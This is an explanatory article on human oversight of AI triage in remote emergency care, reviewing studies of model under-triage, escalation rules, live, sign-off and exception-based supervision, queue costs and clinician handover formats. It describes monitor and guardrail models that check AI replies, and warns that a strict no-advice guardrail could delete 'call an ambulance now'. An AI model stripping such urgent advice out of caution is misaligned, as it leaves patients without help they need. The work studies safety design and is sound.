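When models miss an emergency, they usually rate it one level too low. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave 112 written psychiatric cases to models from eight companies, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), and in all 23 they recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Of all 786 wrong ratings, 763 were too urgent.

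The 5.5% may make the models look better than they are. Each message contained every fact needed for the decision, and the median length was 564 words, which few people in a crisis would write. On the other hand, the correct answer in psychiatry is uncertain. Two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time.

In *IyawoBench v2.0*, Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026) found a much larger downgrade in a small model. They built 200 synthetic fever cases from the statistics of 1,200 visits to Nigerian health centres, and 100 of the cases needed immediate referral. Llama 3.1 8B gave 77 of those 100 a same-day referral instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B downgraded none. All three models score 100% if a same-day referral counts as safe, which is how an earlier version of the benchmark scored them. Gabriel and Olawuyi work for a company that runs such a triage service, and their cases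 included vital signs that a caller at home wouldn't have.

A designer can use this pattern by setting the trigger one level lower, so that a human immediately takes up every case the model rates as same-day or as needing care within 48 hours. A human would then have seen all 23 missed psychiatric emergencies and all 77 downgraded fevers. Humans would also have had more cases to review, including the 19 of 40 mild fevers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated as needing referral that day or sooner.

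### Why fixed rules should override the model

Suppose the 66-year-old woman with chest pressure types her complaint into a chat. A fixed rule outside the model checks every message and sends the case to a human if the patient reports chest pain or pressure. The model can add escalations of its own, but it can't cancel this one, even if it correctly attributes her symptoms to heartburn.

One reason for this arrangement is that a model can detect the danger and still give the wrong advice. Mount Sinai reports that in one asthma scenario, ChatGPT Health's explanation named early warning signs of respiratory failure, but it advised waiting. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, looked for the cause inside three small open models, Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B. They trained a simple classifier to tell emergencies from other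 cases using only the model's internal activity. The classifier was almost perfect on activity from when the model read the case (0.95 to 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), but it did worse on activity from when the model picked its answer letter, so the information had partly faded by then. Larger commercial models may differ, and nobody outside the companies can examine them this way.

AI advice also changes with wording that has no medical meaning. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote patients' descriptions in a more colourful or more hesitant tone, or changed or removed the patient's gender. They asked physicians and five models whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. On the original text, GPT-4o was about as accurate as the physicians (91.7% against 90.5%). Its accuracy fell by about 10 percentage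 points when the tone was colourful.

The rewrites might have accidentally changed the medical details, so the team repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. In those cases, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on average, while accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 3.5 for Llama-3.3-70B, 1.3 for MedGemma-27B, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. A frightened caller is likely to use the kind of language that affected these models, though all five are now old.

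The newest models in any of these triage studies are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released by March 2026. There seem to be no published tests of later models on such cases. The studies also used written cases or stored messages. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji argues that the decisive test is real-world triage, where he thinks human clinicians currently have the advantage.

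Staff can also inspect a fixed rule. Before the service opens, they can run a thousand descriptions of chest pain through it and count how many it catches. After a missed case, they can add a line and know what has changed, whereas a new instruction to a model may alter its behaviour on cases nobody thought to check.

### What fixed rules miss

A handover rule catches only symptoms that its author listed and the patient mentions. A crude rule that looks for the words "chest" and "pain" misses a patient who says "an elephant is sitting on me" and wrongly flags one who says "no chest pain". Having a language model answer the narrow question "does this patient report chest pressure?" fixes most of these errors, but the rule then has some of the model's sensitivity to wording.

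Handover rules need to consider the patient's history and medicines as well as their symptoms, because symptoms that are harmless in most people can be dangerous in some. *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (Gupta, Kumar and Dang, 2026) includes two such cases among its invented patients: a 62-year-old man with a mild headache and dizziness who had a brief stroke-like attack six months earlier, and a woman with minor bruising and bleeding who takes the blood thinner warfarin. A list of warning symptoms would miss both patients, and a longer list that escalated every headache would send doctors more cases than they could handle.

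Telephone nurses already use guidelines that are much more detailed than a list of red flags. For each complaint, a guideline lists questions from most to least urgent, and the first "yes" decides what the patient should do. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.2 follow 314 of these guidelines. The model picks the guideline that fits the complaint and answers its questions one by one. Ordinary code then finds the most urgent question answered "yes" and looks up the recommendation, so the model never chooses the urgency itself.

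This system gave the correct recommendation in 95% of 566 scenarios, compared with 47% for GPT-5.2 without the guidelines. Over-triage fell from 44% to 2%. Subtracting correct and over-triaged cases from the total leaves under-triage rates of at most about 3% for the system and 9% for GPT-5.2 without the guidelines. On a subset of 50 scenarios, the system got 98% right and a panel of five expert nurses got 94.4% right.

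These figures show that the model can follow a guideline, but they show much less about whether patients would be safe. The guidelines' publisher wrote the scenarios, each to test one question, and the publisher's answer counted as correct. The model received a tidy note like those nurses write during a call, after someone had already asked the right questions.

The system also treats anything the note doesn't mention as absent. If nobody asked about blood in the vomit, the answer is "no". That is tolerable for a complete note but dangerous in a chat, where patients leave things out. A patient-facing version needs a third answer, "unknown". The AI should ask every emergency-level question whose answer is unknown, and hand over if any remain unanswered.

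### Uncertainty and disagreement

Handing over to a human whenever the model is unsure could catch cases that no rule foresees, but models are often wrong without any sign of doubt. When Weilnhammer and colleagues asked each chatbot to rate its confidence, 95.6% of the 1,665 ratings were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies. Escalating every case rated below "high" would have sent about 73 cases to a human and caught none of the 23.

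Asking the model again doesn't help much either. When Janiszewski and colleagues repeated their runs, GPT-5.2 without guidelines made systematic errors rather than random ones, so a second answer would often repeat the first. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested how ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, check their own work. Each model produced something with a given property, such as a valid example of a medical concept, and then judged whether its output had that property. The models that more often judged that it did also repeated more clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This is a correlation across ten models, and the study didn't test triage, but it undermines the idea that an answer is safe because the model judged it correct on a second look.

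Comparing two models can be useful because they may make different mistakes. Zhou and Li (2026) tested this in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, using 300 real messages from an online medical site. They used six small or inexpensive models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and four open ones (Mistral-7B, Llama3.1-8B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Qwen3-8B). Agreement between two models was reliable when both chose self-care, but not when both chose urgent review by a clinician.

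Only 26 of the 300 messages were emergencies, too few to show how often two models would both label an emergency as self-care. Almost half (144) were self-care cases, which makes agreement on that label more likely to be correct. Both limits weaken the apparent support for a handover rule based on this agreement, although self-care is the one outcome for which the service would like to spare the clinician.

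Models can also make the same mistake. Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected 12 free-text answers from six models on the symptom-only asthma scenario from the Mount Sinai test, and none sent the patient straight to the emergency department. Any two of the models would therefore have agreed. Disagreement between models is a good reason to call a human, but the AI should not skip the handover just because the models agree.

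### Distress, confusion and a request for a human

Confusion can itself be a symptom of a stroke, low blood sugar or a severe infection, and it makes the patient's other answers unreliable. Software can look for answers that contradict one another or don't fit the question. It will wrongly flag some people writing in a second language, which will take up a few minutes of a clinician's time.

People who are in danger but calm are the harder problem. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a suicide hotline in high-risk situations, but in the Mount Sinai test the alert appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when users described how they meant to hurt themselves. A specific plan for self-harm should be a fixed red flag, however calm the person sounds. The list of red flags also has to include psychiatric emergencies without suicidal intent. In the psychiatric emergencies they missed,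 the models often described severe deterioration or a patient who could no longer protect himself, but still recommended care within 24 to 48 hours because he reported no active suicidal intent or violence.

A patient who asks for a human should get one, regardless of the model's assessment. This trigger fails if the software recognises only a few phrases or responds to the request with another question. A button on the screen or a key on the phone avoids both problems. If there is no red flag, the patient can wait in the ordinary queue while the AI keeps checking for one. Some patients are too ill to ask or don't know that they can, so the service can't assume that patients who don't ask for a human don't need one.

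### Silence, elapsed time and technical failure

When a patient stops answering, the software can't tell whether she has collapsed, lost her connection or stepped away. If she has already reported a red-flag symptom, a human should call her back at once and send an ambulance if nobody picks up. Otherwise, the service can keep the case open and try again a few minutes later. The AI has to ask for her phone number and location at the start, because it can't get them once she stops answering.

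A time limit can stop conversations from going on too long without a decision. For example, a service might hand over any conversation in which the AI hasn't ruled out the red flags within three minutes. The limit is the same however ill the patient is, so a short one interrupts many harmless conversations and a long one delays handover in some emergencies.

Patients who are already waiting also need a timer, because they can get worse. Gupta and colleagues propose a fresh assessment every five minutes. But frequent checks make a false alarm more likely during the wait. If each check has a 3% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a patient who waits 100 minutes goes through 20 checks and has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm.

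Technical failures are common enough to plan for. In the psychiatric study, 17 of 1,680 requests initially produced no usable response because they timed out or nothing was saved, and in 9 more the software couldn't read the rating in the answer. Six trials could never be completed because Grok-3 and Grok-4 were no longer on the platform the researchers used. In Zhou and Li's experiments, up to 2.7% of a model's answers fitted none of the four categories. At a failure rate of 1%, a service with 10,000 contacts would leave 100 patients without an answer.

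Researchers can leave technical failures out of their statistics, but a service has to count each one as an escalation. The program that detects these failures must run separately from the model, or it may fail at the same time. In an outage, the service must hand over every open conversation at once, so it needs a plan for extra staff.

### What a more cautious threshold costs

All these triggers can be more or less sensitive. Suppose that a service receives 10,000 contacts, of which 300 are emergencies, and that a physician needs 8 minutes for each case the AI escalates. The designer can choose between two settings:

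| | Standard setting | Cautious setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 99% |
| Specificity | 85% | 70% |
| Emergencies escalated | 285 | 297 |
| Emergencies missed | 15 | 3 |
| Other patients escalated | 1,455 | 2,910 |
| All escalated cases | 1,740 | 3,207 |
| Physician-hours | 232 | 428 |

The cautious setting catches 12 more emergencies than the standard setting but takes 196 more hours of physicians' time, or about 16 hours per additional emergency. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the 12 patients have and what else the physicians could do with the time. About one escalated case in eleven is a real emergency under the cautious setting, compared with about one in six under the standard setting, so physicians are more tempted to skim.

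This calculation assumes a physician is free for every case. Suppose instead that the 10,000 contacts arrive evenly over one week and two physicians are on duty day and night. Together they have 336 hours, enough for 2,520 cases. Under the standard setting, they can see all 1,740 cases, including the 285 emergencies. Under the cautious setting, 687 of the 3,207 cases are still waiting at the end of the week. If the physicians take cases in order of arrival, they see only about 233 of the 297 emergencies, about 52 fewer than under the standard setting, even though the AI found 12 more.

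Even 233 is too favourable, because the delay grows all week. By the last day, a new patient would join a queue of almost 700 others and wait nearly two days.

Sorting the queue recovers part of the gain. If the physicians first see the cases that the standard setting would have escalated, they reach all 285 emergencies among them. In the remaining 104 hours, they can see about half of the additional cases and so reach about 6 of the 12 additional emergencies.

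Adding a third physician clears the backlog, but patients still wait. If calls arrive at random and case lengths vary widely, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 1 minute under the standard setting and 13 minutes under the cautious one. Unless the service sorts its queue by urgency, every emergency is subject to the longer wait, including the 285 that the standard setting would also have caught. Real calls cluster in the evenings and at weekends, which makes the waits longer.

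Gupta and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulated Indian outpatient department with 368 patients and six physicians. Their AI repeatedly reassessed waiting patients and checked their histories, and the high-urgency group grew from 36 to about 178. Patients in that group waited 52 minutes on average, compared with 1 minute under fixed rules applied once at registration. Critical patients waited 7.5 minutes instead of 0.9. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI, because many of the patients it moved up would otherwise have been in a lower group, and the average wait in the lowest group was 86 minutes under the fixed rules. The simulation drew each deterioration at random, at rates the researchers chose, so it can show how escalating this often affects a queue, but not whether the escalations were right.

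A designer should therefore choose the threshold and the number of physicians together, based on demand in the busiest hour rather than the weekly average. The service also needs a rule for when the queue still fills up. Red-flag cases can go straight to a dispatcher, who can send an ambulance without waiting for the physician, and nurses can take the cases with the lowest ratings. The software should not raise its own threshold to shorten the queue, because the patients it stopped escalating would be missing from the waiting times.

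## Three ways to supervise the AI

Escalation triggers bring a human into some conversations, but a service also has to choose among three ways for clinicians to supervise the rest. Under live supervision, a clinician watches the AI's conversation and can stop it. Under sign-off review, the AI gathers the information and drafts a plan, but no advice reaches the patient until a clinician approves it. Under supervision by exception, the AI acts alone, and a clinician sees only the cases it escalates and a sample for audit.

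These arrangements need very different numbers of physicians. In the earlier example of a service with 10,000 contacts, the AI at its standard setting escalates 1,740 cases, each of which takes a physician 8 minutes. Suppose that a chat with the AI lasts 15 minutes and that a live supervisor then talks to the patient for another 5. Suppose also that reviewing a finished case takes 9 minutes, which is 60% of the time a physician would need to hold the chat personally. Google measured roughly this share in 2025.

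| | Live supervision | Sign-off review | Supervision by exception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the physician sees | Each message as it appears | The transcript, a summary and a draft reply, once the questions are over | Escalated cases and the audit sample |
| When the physician can act | At any point in the chat | Before the patient gets any advice | After the AI escalates, or after the case has closed |
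| Physician-hours for 10,000 contacts | 3,333 | 1,500 | 232, plus the audit |
| Patients per physician-hour | 3 | 6 to 7 | 43 |
| Emergencies it suits | Unstable patients | Problems that can safely wait an hour or so | Clear red flags, where the AI only has to call for help |

### A physician watching every chat

Google and a Boston hospital tried live supervision with real patients between April and November 2025. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults used AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a Google research system that questions patients by text chat. All of them had an appointment within the next five days for urgent care, which in the United States means a prompt visit for a problem that is not an emergency. AMIE took each patient's history and presented possible diagnoses for the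 patient to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript and a summary.

A board-certified internist watched every chat from beginning to end. The patient shared her screen over a video call, and the physician stayed on the call with camera and microphone off. Google Research compares this oversight to the way trainee clinicians talk to patients under close supervision. Seven physicians shared the work, and they had instructions to stop the chat if any of these four criteria applied:

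- immediate concern that the patient might harm herself or others
- significant emotional distress from the interaction with the AI
- potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgment
- an explicit request from the patient to end the session

After each chat, the supervisor debriefed the patient on the same call, addressing her concerns and correcting anything AMIE had got wrong. The debrief makes supervisors less likely to stop a chat, because they can correct a harmless mistake a few minutes later.

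None of the supervisors stopped a chat, but they spoke up three times, during the chat or at the end. One asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Two of the three remarks concerned emergencies, although the clinic's triage staff had already decided that none of these patients needed emergency care.

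That earlier decision is the main reason the study provides little evidence about remote emergency care. None of the participants went on to emergency care from the chat, and Brodeur and colleagues say that AMIE's ability to handle such patients has not been studied. They also excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose complaint concerned mental health. The participants knew that a doctor was watching, which may have changed how they wrote. In addition, 100 chats are too few to rule out a rare but dangerous error.

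Two further participants had to leave during the chat because their real concern was on the exclusion list. The screening beforehand had missed them because the clinic's records gave a different reason for the visit. In an emergency service, the same kind of mismatch could put a patient with a heart attack in the queue for indigestion.

AMIE's diagnoses were fairly good. Ninety-eight patients attended their appointments, and eight weeks later three internists read the medical records to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included the final diagnosis, or something very close, in 88 cases (90%). That match was among the first three in 73 cases (75%) and first in 55 (56%). In 52 cases, though, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgment without a confirming test. Many of the clinic's doctors had also read AMIE's list before the visit, so their diagnoses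 were not fully independent of it.

Physicians who didn't know the source of each treatment plan then compared AMIE's plans with those of the clinic's doctors. They preferred the doctor's plan in 26 cases and AMIE's in 25, and rated 47 pairs as equal. They found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had an advantage because they could examine the patient and read her records in addition to AMIE's summary. Still, AMIE's weakness in practicality and cost-effectiveness matters more in an ambulance service than in a clinic, because a crew or hospital bed used unnecessarily is unavailable to someone else.

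Live supervision was also hard to set up. Of the 114 people who started, seven dropped out because of protocol deviations or technical trouble on their side, and five because the system failed. Supervisors had to talk many patients through microphone and screen-sharing permissions. A frightened patient can't be expected to manage that, so an emergency service should give the physician direct access to the chat without going through the patient's device.

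Alan, a French health insurer, uses a looser form of live supervision. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté et al., 2024) describes Mo, an AI that Alan added in the summer of 2024 to a chat service where members could already reach a doctor between 7 a.m. and midnight. According to Alan, a doctor checks every message from Mo within 15 minutes, can edit replies or take over the conversation, and writes a summary for the patient at the end. One doctor can probably follow several chats this way, because none of them needs constant watching.

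In an emergency, fifteen minutes is too long to wait for Mo's reply to be checked. If the reply goes out before the check, a wrong answer can go uncorrected for that long, and if it is held until the check, the patient has to wait for it. Alan does not let Mo handle high-risk conversations. In a three-week study, only 926 of more than 1,500 conversations were eligible.

### How g-AMIE separates questions from advice

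In Google's version of sign-off review, the physician takes no part in the conversation with the patient. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) introduces g-AMIE, or "guardrailed AMIE", which questions the patient but may not give her individual medical advice. This rules out diagnosing her or recommending anything specific to her needs, such as a drug, test, referral or change in habits.

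The conversation has three phases. g-AMIE first takes a broad history until it has enough information for a preliminary list of diagnoses. It then asks narrower questions to tell those diagnoses apart, and updates the list after each answer. Finally, it summarises what the patient has said, asks for corrections, invites questions and explains that a physician will see the transcript. The first two phases have a limit on the number of turns.

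Worried patients press for a diagnosis, and a model tuned to be helpful may supply one even when instructed not to give advice. A separate guardrail agent therefore checks every reply before the patient sees it. This agent runs on the same language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) but has its own instructions. If it finds advice, it rewrites the reply, at most three times to limit the patient's wait. When one patient asked whether her symptoms could mean cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry and declined to discuss specific possibilities.

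Three medical students labelled whether 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations gave individual advice, and their agreement was only 80%. The guardrail agent classified 96% of turns correctly when measured against the labels of the two students who agreed most with each other.

After the chat, another agent writes a SOAP note, a standard format that most physicians learn in training. For the woman with chest pressure, it would contain:

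- **Subjective:** what she reports, such as when the pressure began, what makes it worse, her past illnesses, medicines and allergies
- **Objective:** measurements and test results, which in a text chat means whatever she can read off a device at home
- **Assessment:** the possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with reasons
- **Plan:** the tests, treatments, referrals and follow-up that the AI proposes

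The agent writes the first two parts from the transcript and bases the assessment and plan on them. It enters "N/A" where the patient gave no information. Finally, it drafts a message to the patient in plain language.

The physician reviews all this on a screen that Google designed with ten outpatient physicians. The main complaint is at the top, the full transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit the note and the draft, and must then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. She can use the transcript to check whether the note matches what the patient said.

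### What the g-AMIE study found

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement on 60 invented cases. In only half of them does British guidance expect a physician associate, a clinician with shorter training than a doctor, to diagnose or manage the condition independently. Actors played each case three times by text chat: once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician who had only a few years' experience, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The two human groups (20 clinicians each) worked under the same ban on advice and wrote their own notes and messages.

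Twenty more experienced primary care physicians then reviewed the cases without knowing who had asked the questions. Independent physicians rated the results before and after this review, and a language model compared the diagnoses with the correct answers.

| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
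| Red-flag items covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation. The comparison is between two studies, because no physicians in the 2025 study held ordinary consultations. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the human clinicians' cases, probably because its notes were longer. Seven of the reviewing physicians gave interviews afterwards and described the editing as mentally demanding.

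The physician's review added little. In 93.3% of g-AMIE's cases, the physician's edits did not improve the quality of the diagnoses, and in 21.7% they made it worse. The independent raters thought the physician had edited the message inappropriately in 43.3% of cases. The raters and physicians may have disagreed about what a good note looks like, since the physicians were writing for an imaginary clinic.

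The most worrying result for emergency care, which isn't in the table, is that all three groups failed several times to recommend urgent care when a case needed it. They rarely recommended it unnecessarily. The reviewing physicians often added an escalation to the note. g-AMIE also missed about a third of the red-flag items, although Vedadi and colleagues point out that a good clinician wouldn't ask about every one.

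g-AMIE's notes also contained errors. In one, it left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Invented or misremembered details were about as common in its notes (12.5%) as in those written by humans (21% and 14.3%).

The comparison was unfair to the humans. Doctors learn to link their questions to a diagnosis and to tell the patient what they think, but the study made them hold back without training them to do so. The study's clinicians also couldn't see or hear the patient, whereas primary care normally involves at least one of these. The results therefore don't show that g-AMIE takes a better history than a doctor working normally. The patients were actors, with no illness that could worsen while they typed. Google paid for the study, and almost all of its authors work there.

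Sign-off review already exists outside the laboratory. Vedadi and colleagues mention K Health, a virtual clinic whose chatbot interviews patients and suggests diagnoses and treatments. Its clinicians review the transcript, deal with the patient directly and must approve every prescription.

### Leaving the AI alone until it calls

Supervision by exception can cover far more patients. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coach that patients of Grow Therapy, a US mental health company, use between therapy sessions. The coach held 352,649 conversations in about ten months.

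Two language models receive each patient message at the same time. One writes the coach's reply, and the other only checks for danger, such as suicidal thoughts, psychotic symptoms, violence at home or a medical emergency. If the danger seems moderate, the coach asks about the patient's safety and suggests sources of help. If it seems serious, the software pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and notifies the patient's therapist, who decides whether the patient may use the coach again.

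Another model scores every conversation for quality. Psychologists and social workers then read some of them, starting with those that triggered safety alerts. They sample low-scoring and unusually long conversations more heavily, and add a random sample of the others for comparison. Reviewers found poor quality about four times as often in conversations the model had flagged as in the rest.

Scult and colleagues argue that having clinicians read every conversation doesn't work at this scale. At 8 minutes per conversation, it would take about 155 hours a day, or the work of some 27 full-time clinicians. That is a small share of the company's network of more than 25,000 clinicians. Their better argument is that people who watch for rare events lose concentration after about half an hour, so a clinician who reads hundreds of harmless chats may overlook the dangerous one. The same problem affects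 live supervision and sign-off review. However, three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, which saves money if readers accept the argument.

A more basic weakness of supervision by exception in an emergency service is that the physician never sees an emergency the AI fails to recognise. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, who took no part in Mount Sinai's ChatGPT Health study, is quoted by Mount Sinai as saying that language models are "least safe at the clinical extremes". These are the cases an AI would have to escalate. A second model that only looks for danger may overlook the same patients.

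An audit is a poor substitute for a physician who sees the case in time. In the example service, the AI closes 8,260 cases without a human, and 15 of them are emergencies. If staff read a random 200 of these cases, the sample has a 70% chance of containing none of the 15. Even if it contains one, the patient may already have been at home for a week. Audits are better at finding errors that the AI makes often. Sampling the riskiest cases, as Grow Therapy does, raises the chance of finding a missed emergency.

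Changes made after an audit can create new risks. Grow Therapy's reviewers found that the safety model was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources, so the company adjusted its thresholds. Scult and colleagues report that this reduced false alarms without causing the model to miss real danger. In a medical service, the same change could be dangerous, because a racing heart, a tight chest and breathlessness can come from panic or from a clot in the lung.

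### Why sign-off is too slow when minutes matter

Suppose the woman with chest pressure mentions it in her first message to a service that relies on sign-off review alone. The AI questions her for 15 minutes. Her case then waits in the physicians' queue, say for the 13 minutes that the cautious threshold produced earlier, and the physician needs 9 minutes to review it. After 37 minutes, the service advises her to call an ambulance, although it has had the decisive fact since her first message.

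A faster reviewer would shorten the delay only a little, because much of it is built into the method. g-AMIE keeps asking questions until it has narrowed down the diagnosis or reached its turn limit. Emergency care often has to start sooner, and a dispatcher sends the ambulance before anybody knows whether the cause is a heart attack or a torn artery. Because the review is separate from the questions, no physician has to be free during the chat. This is the main advantage of sign-off review in a clinic, but in an emergency it leaves nobody responsible for the patient while she waits.

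The ban on advice makes this worse. Read literally, it covers "call an ambulance now", since that is a recommendation about one patient's care. A guardrail agent that applied the ban strictly would delete the most important sentence in the conversation. *Establishing AI-driven evaluation standards and human-in-the-loop guidance* (Song, Luan and Chen, 2026) warns of a similar failure in AI first-aid coaching, where a model might offer general disclaimers instead of life-saving instructions. The paper proposes that a human join by video link in every real emergency and that the AI coach alone only in training. It is an opinion piece, but it is based on a sound distinction between urgent tasks and tasks that can wait.

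The note also describes the patient only as she was when the chat ended, so a physician who opens it 20 minutes later cannot know that she has since begun to sweat and vomit. If the physician does recognise an emergency, the g-AMIE screen offers only a message or a follow-up visit. The reviewing physicians asked for buttons to call the patient back and to send an ambulance.

### Combining the three

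A remote emergency service can use each form of supervision for the patients it suits.

If a red flag appears, the AI immediately alerts a dispatcher and gives the patient an instruction that physicians wrote in advance, such as to call the emergency number and unlock the front door. The ban on advice must explicitly exempt these instructions. Supervision by exception applies here only to raising the urgency.

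If the patient is unstable, a physician takes over the conversation live and asks the questions, while the AI may take notes. The service has to define "unstable" beforehand, for example as a red flag before an ambulance has arrived, or symptoms that get worse from one answer to the next. A physician reviewing finished cases can't be relied on to answer within seconds, so another physician on the shift should have live takeover as their only task. Once paramedics have called a tele-emergency physician, she can also supervise any AI they use live, without additional staff.

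All other patients wait for sign-off before they get individual advice, including advice to stay at home. While they wait, the AI asks them at intervals whether anything has changed. A new red flag takes a patient out of the queue, and any other change appears at the top of the physician's screen. Every case needs a deadline after which a human calls the patient.

Sign-off takes by far the most physician time in this arrangement. In the example, reviewing the 8,260 cases that the AI doesn't escalate would take 1,239 hours, on top of the 232 hours for the others. If the contacts came in over one week, the service would need about nine physicians on duty day and night. If sign-off caught all 15 missed emergencies, physicians would have spent about 83 hours on it for each one. With the more cautious threshold described earlier, they spent about 16 hours for each additional emergency found. A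 service that is short of physicians should therefore lower its threshold first and use the remaining hours for sign-off, starting with the patients who would be harmed most if they were wrongly told to stay at home. Nurses can review many of the others.

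## Carrying out the handover

An escalation does nothing for the patient until a human takes over the case. Time to human is the time from the first sign that the patient needs a human to the moment a human has taken responsibility. A service can waste it in ordinary ways. The alert may land in a shared inbox, or two physicians may each assume that the other has answered. A fixed order of steps prevents most of this:

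1. The AI starts urgent help at once. It alerts the dispatcher and shows the patient the prewritten instruction without waiting for the physician, who can still cancel an ambulance that is already on its way.
2. The AI alerts one named person, and the alert keeps sounding until that person responds.
3. The AI sends a summary with the alert. The top line alone gives the physician enough to act on.
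4. The physician accepts the case by pressing a button. Opening the message doesn't count, because she may open it and then turn to another patient.
5. The AI introduces the physician by name and role in the chat before she phones. A frightened patient may not pick up a call from an unknown number.
6. The physician confirms the key facts with the patient: who and where he is, the main symptom, when it began, and his medicines and allergies.
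7. The software records who accepted the case and when, along with the time of every other step.

Nobody seems to have tested this sequence as a whole. Most of its steps come from handovers between clinicians, which researchers have studied for years.

### Who is responsible until a physician accepts

*Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* describes a handover as taking place between two health professionals. An AI is not a health professional and has no accountability to pass on, so nobody is responsible for the patient in the seconds between the red flag and the physician's acceptance unless the service names someone. The oversight duties in the EU AI Act don't settle who is responsible for an individual patient during that time.

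The simplest solution is to make one physician on each shift, the shift lead, responsible for every patient from the first message until another clinician accepts the case. The shift lead can't read every chat, so their job is to answer any alert that nobody else accepts and to call in more staff when too many cases are waiting. The dispatcher is separately responsible for the ambulance.

Responsibility should pass to the physician when she accepts the handover, even though she hasn't yet spoken to the patient. If it passed only after she had confirmed the facts, two physicians would share responsibility for the patient during the most dangerous minute, and each could reasonably leave a decision to the other. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out tasks themselves, likewise recommends deciding in advance who approves orders and who monitors the system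 for declining performance.

### How clinicians hand over to each other

Hospitals teach fixed formats for handovers because tired and busy people leave things out. One such format is SBAR, which stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. A nurse using it on the phone might tell a doctor that a 58-year-old man has had chest pressure for half an hour (situation), that he takes tablets for high blood pressure (background), that this may be a heart attack (assessment) and that the doctor should come now (recommendation). The World Health Organization and Britain's National Health Service recommend the format, according to *The Use of the Situation, Background, Assessment, and Recommendation (SBAR) Form*.

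I-PASS has five parts: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans (what may go wrong and what to do then), and synthesis by the receiver. In the synthesis, the receiver repeats the main points so that the person handing over can correct any errors. Unlike SBAR, I-PASS puts severity first and gives the receiver an active role.

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of I-PASS in nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada. The researchers measured errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, and then measured errors again in the same calendar months as before. The programme included a two-hour workshop, role-play, observation with feedback and a written template. Research nurses searched the records of 10,740 admissions for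 possible errors. Two physicians then classified these without knowing which period each case came from.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that was not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Diagnostic errors | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Preventable harm fell by about one case for every 70 admissions, and handovers took about the same time (2.4 minutes per patient before, 2.5 after). There was little change in harm that better communication couldn't have prevented, which makes it less likely that the hospitals had become safer in general.

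The study had no control group, though, and the nurses who looked for errors knew whether the programme had started. The two physicians classified incidents the same way only 70% of the time. Handovers improved at all nine hospitals, but errors did not change significantly at three of them. Medication errors, about half of the total, did not change significantly either. Because the hospitals introduced everything together, nobody can separate the effect of the format from that of the training.

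Evidence from emergency care is more limited. *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition*, a review, reports moderate evidence that SBAR improves safety, especially on the phone, but little direct evidence about transfers from the emergency department to a ward. People also may not use every part of a format. In *Evaluation of a Novel Handoff Communication Strategy*, researchers scored recordings of emergency physicians handing patients over to ward physicians, 110 before and 110 after the hospital introduced an extended SBAR with read-back. The physicians mentioned the working diagnosis in about 95% of the recordings in both periods. They mentioned the severity of the illness in 7.3% before and 14.5% after, a difference that could be due to chance.

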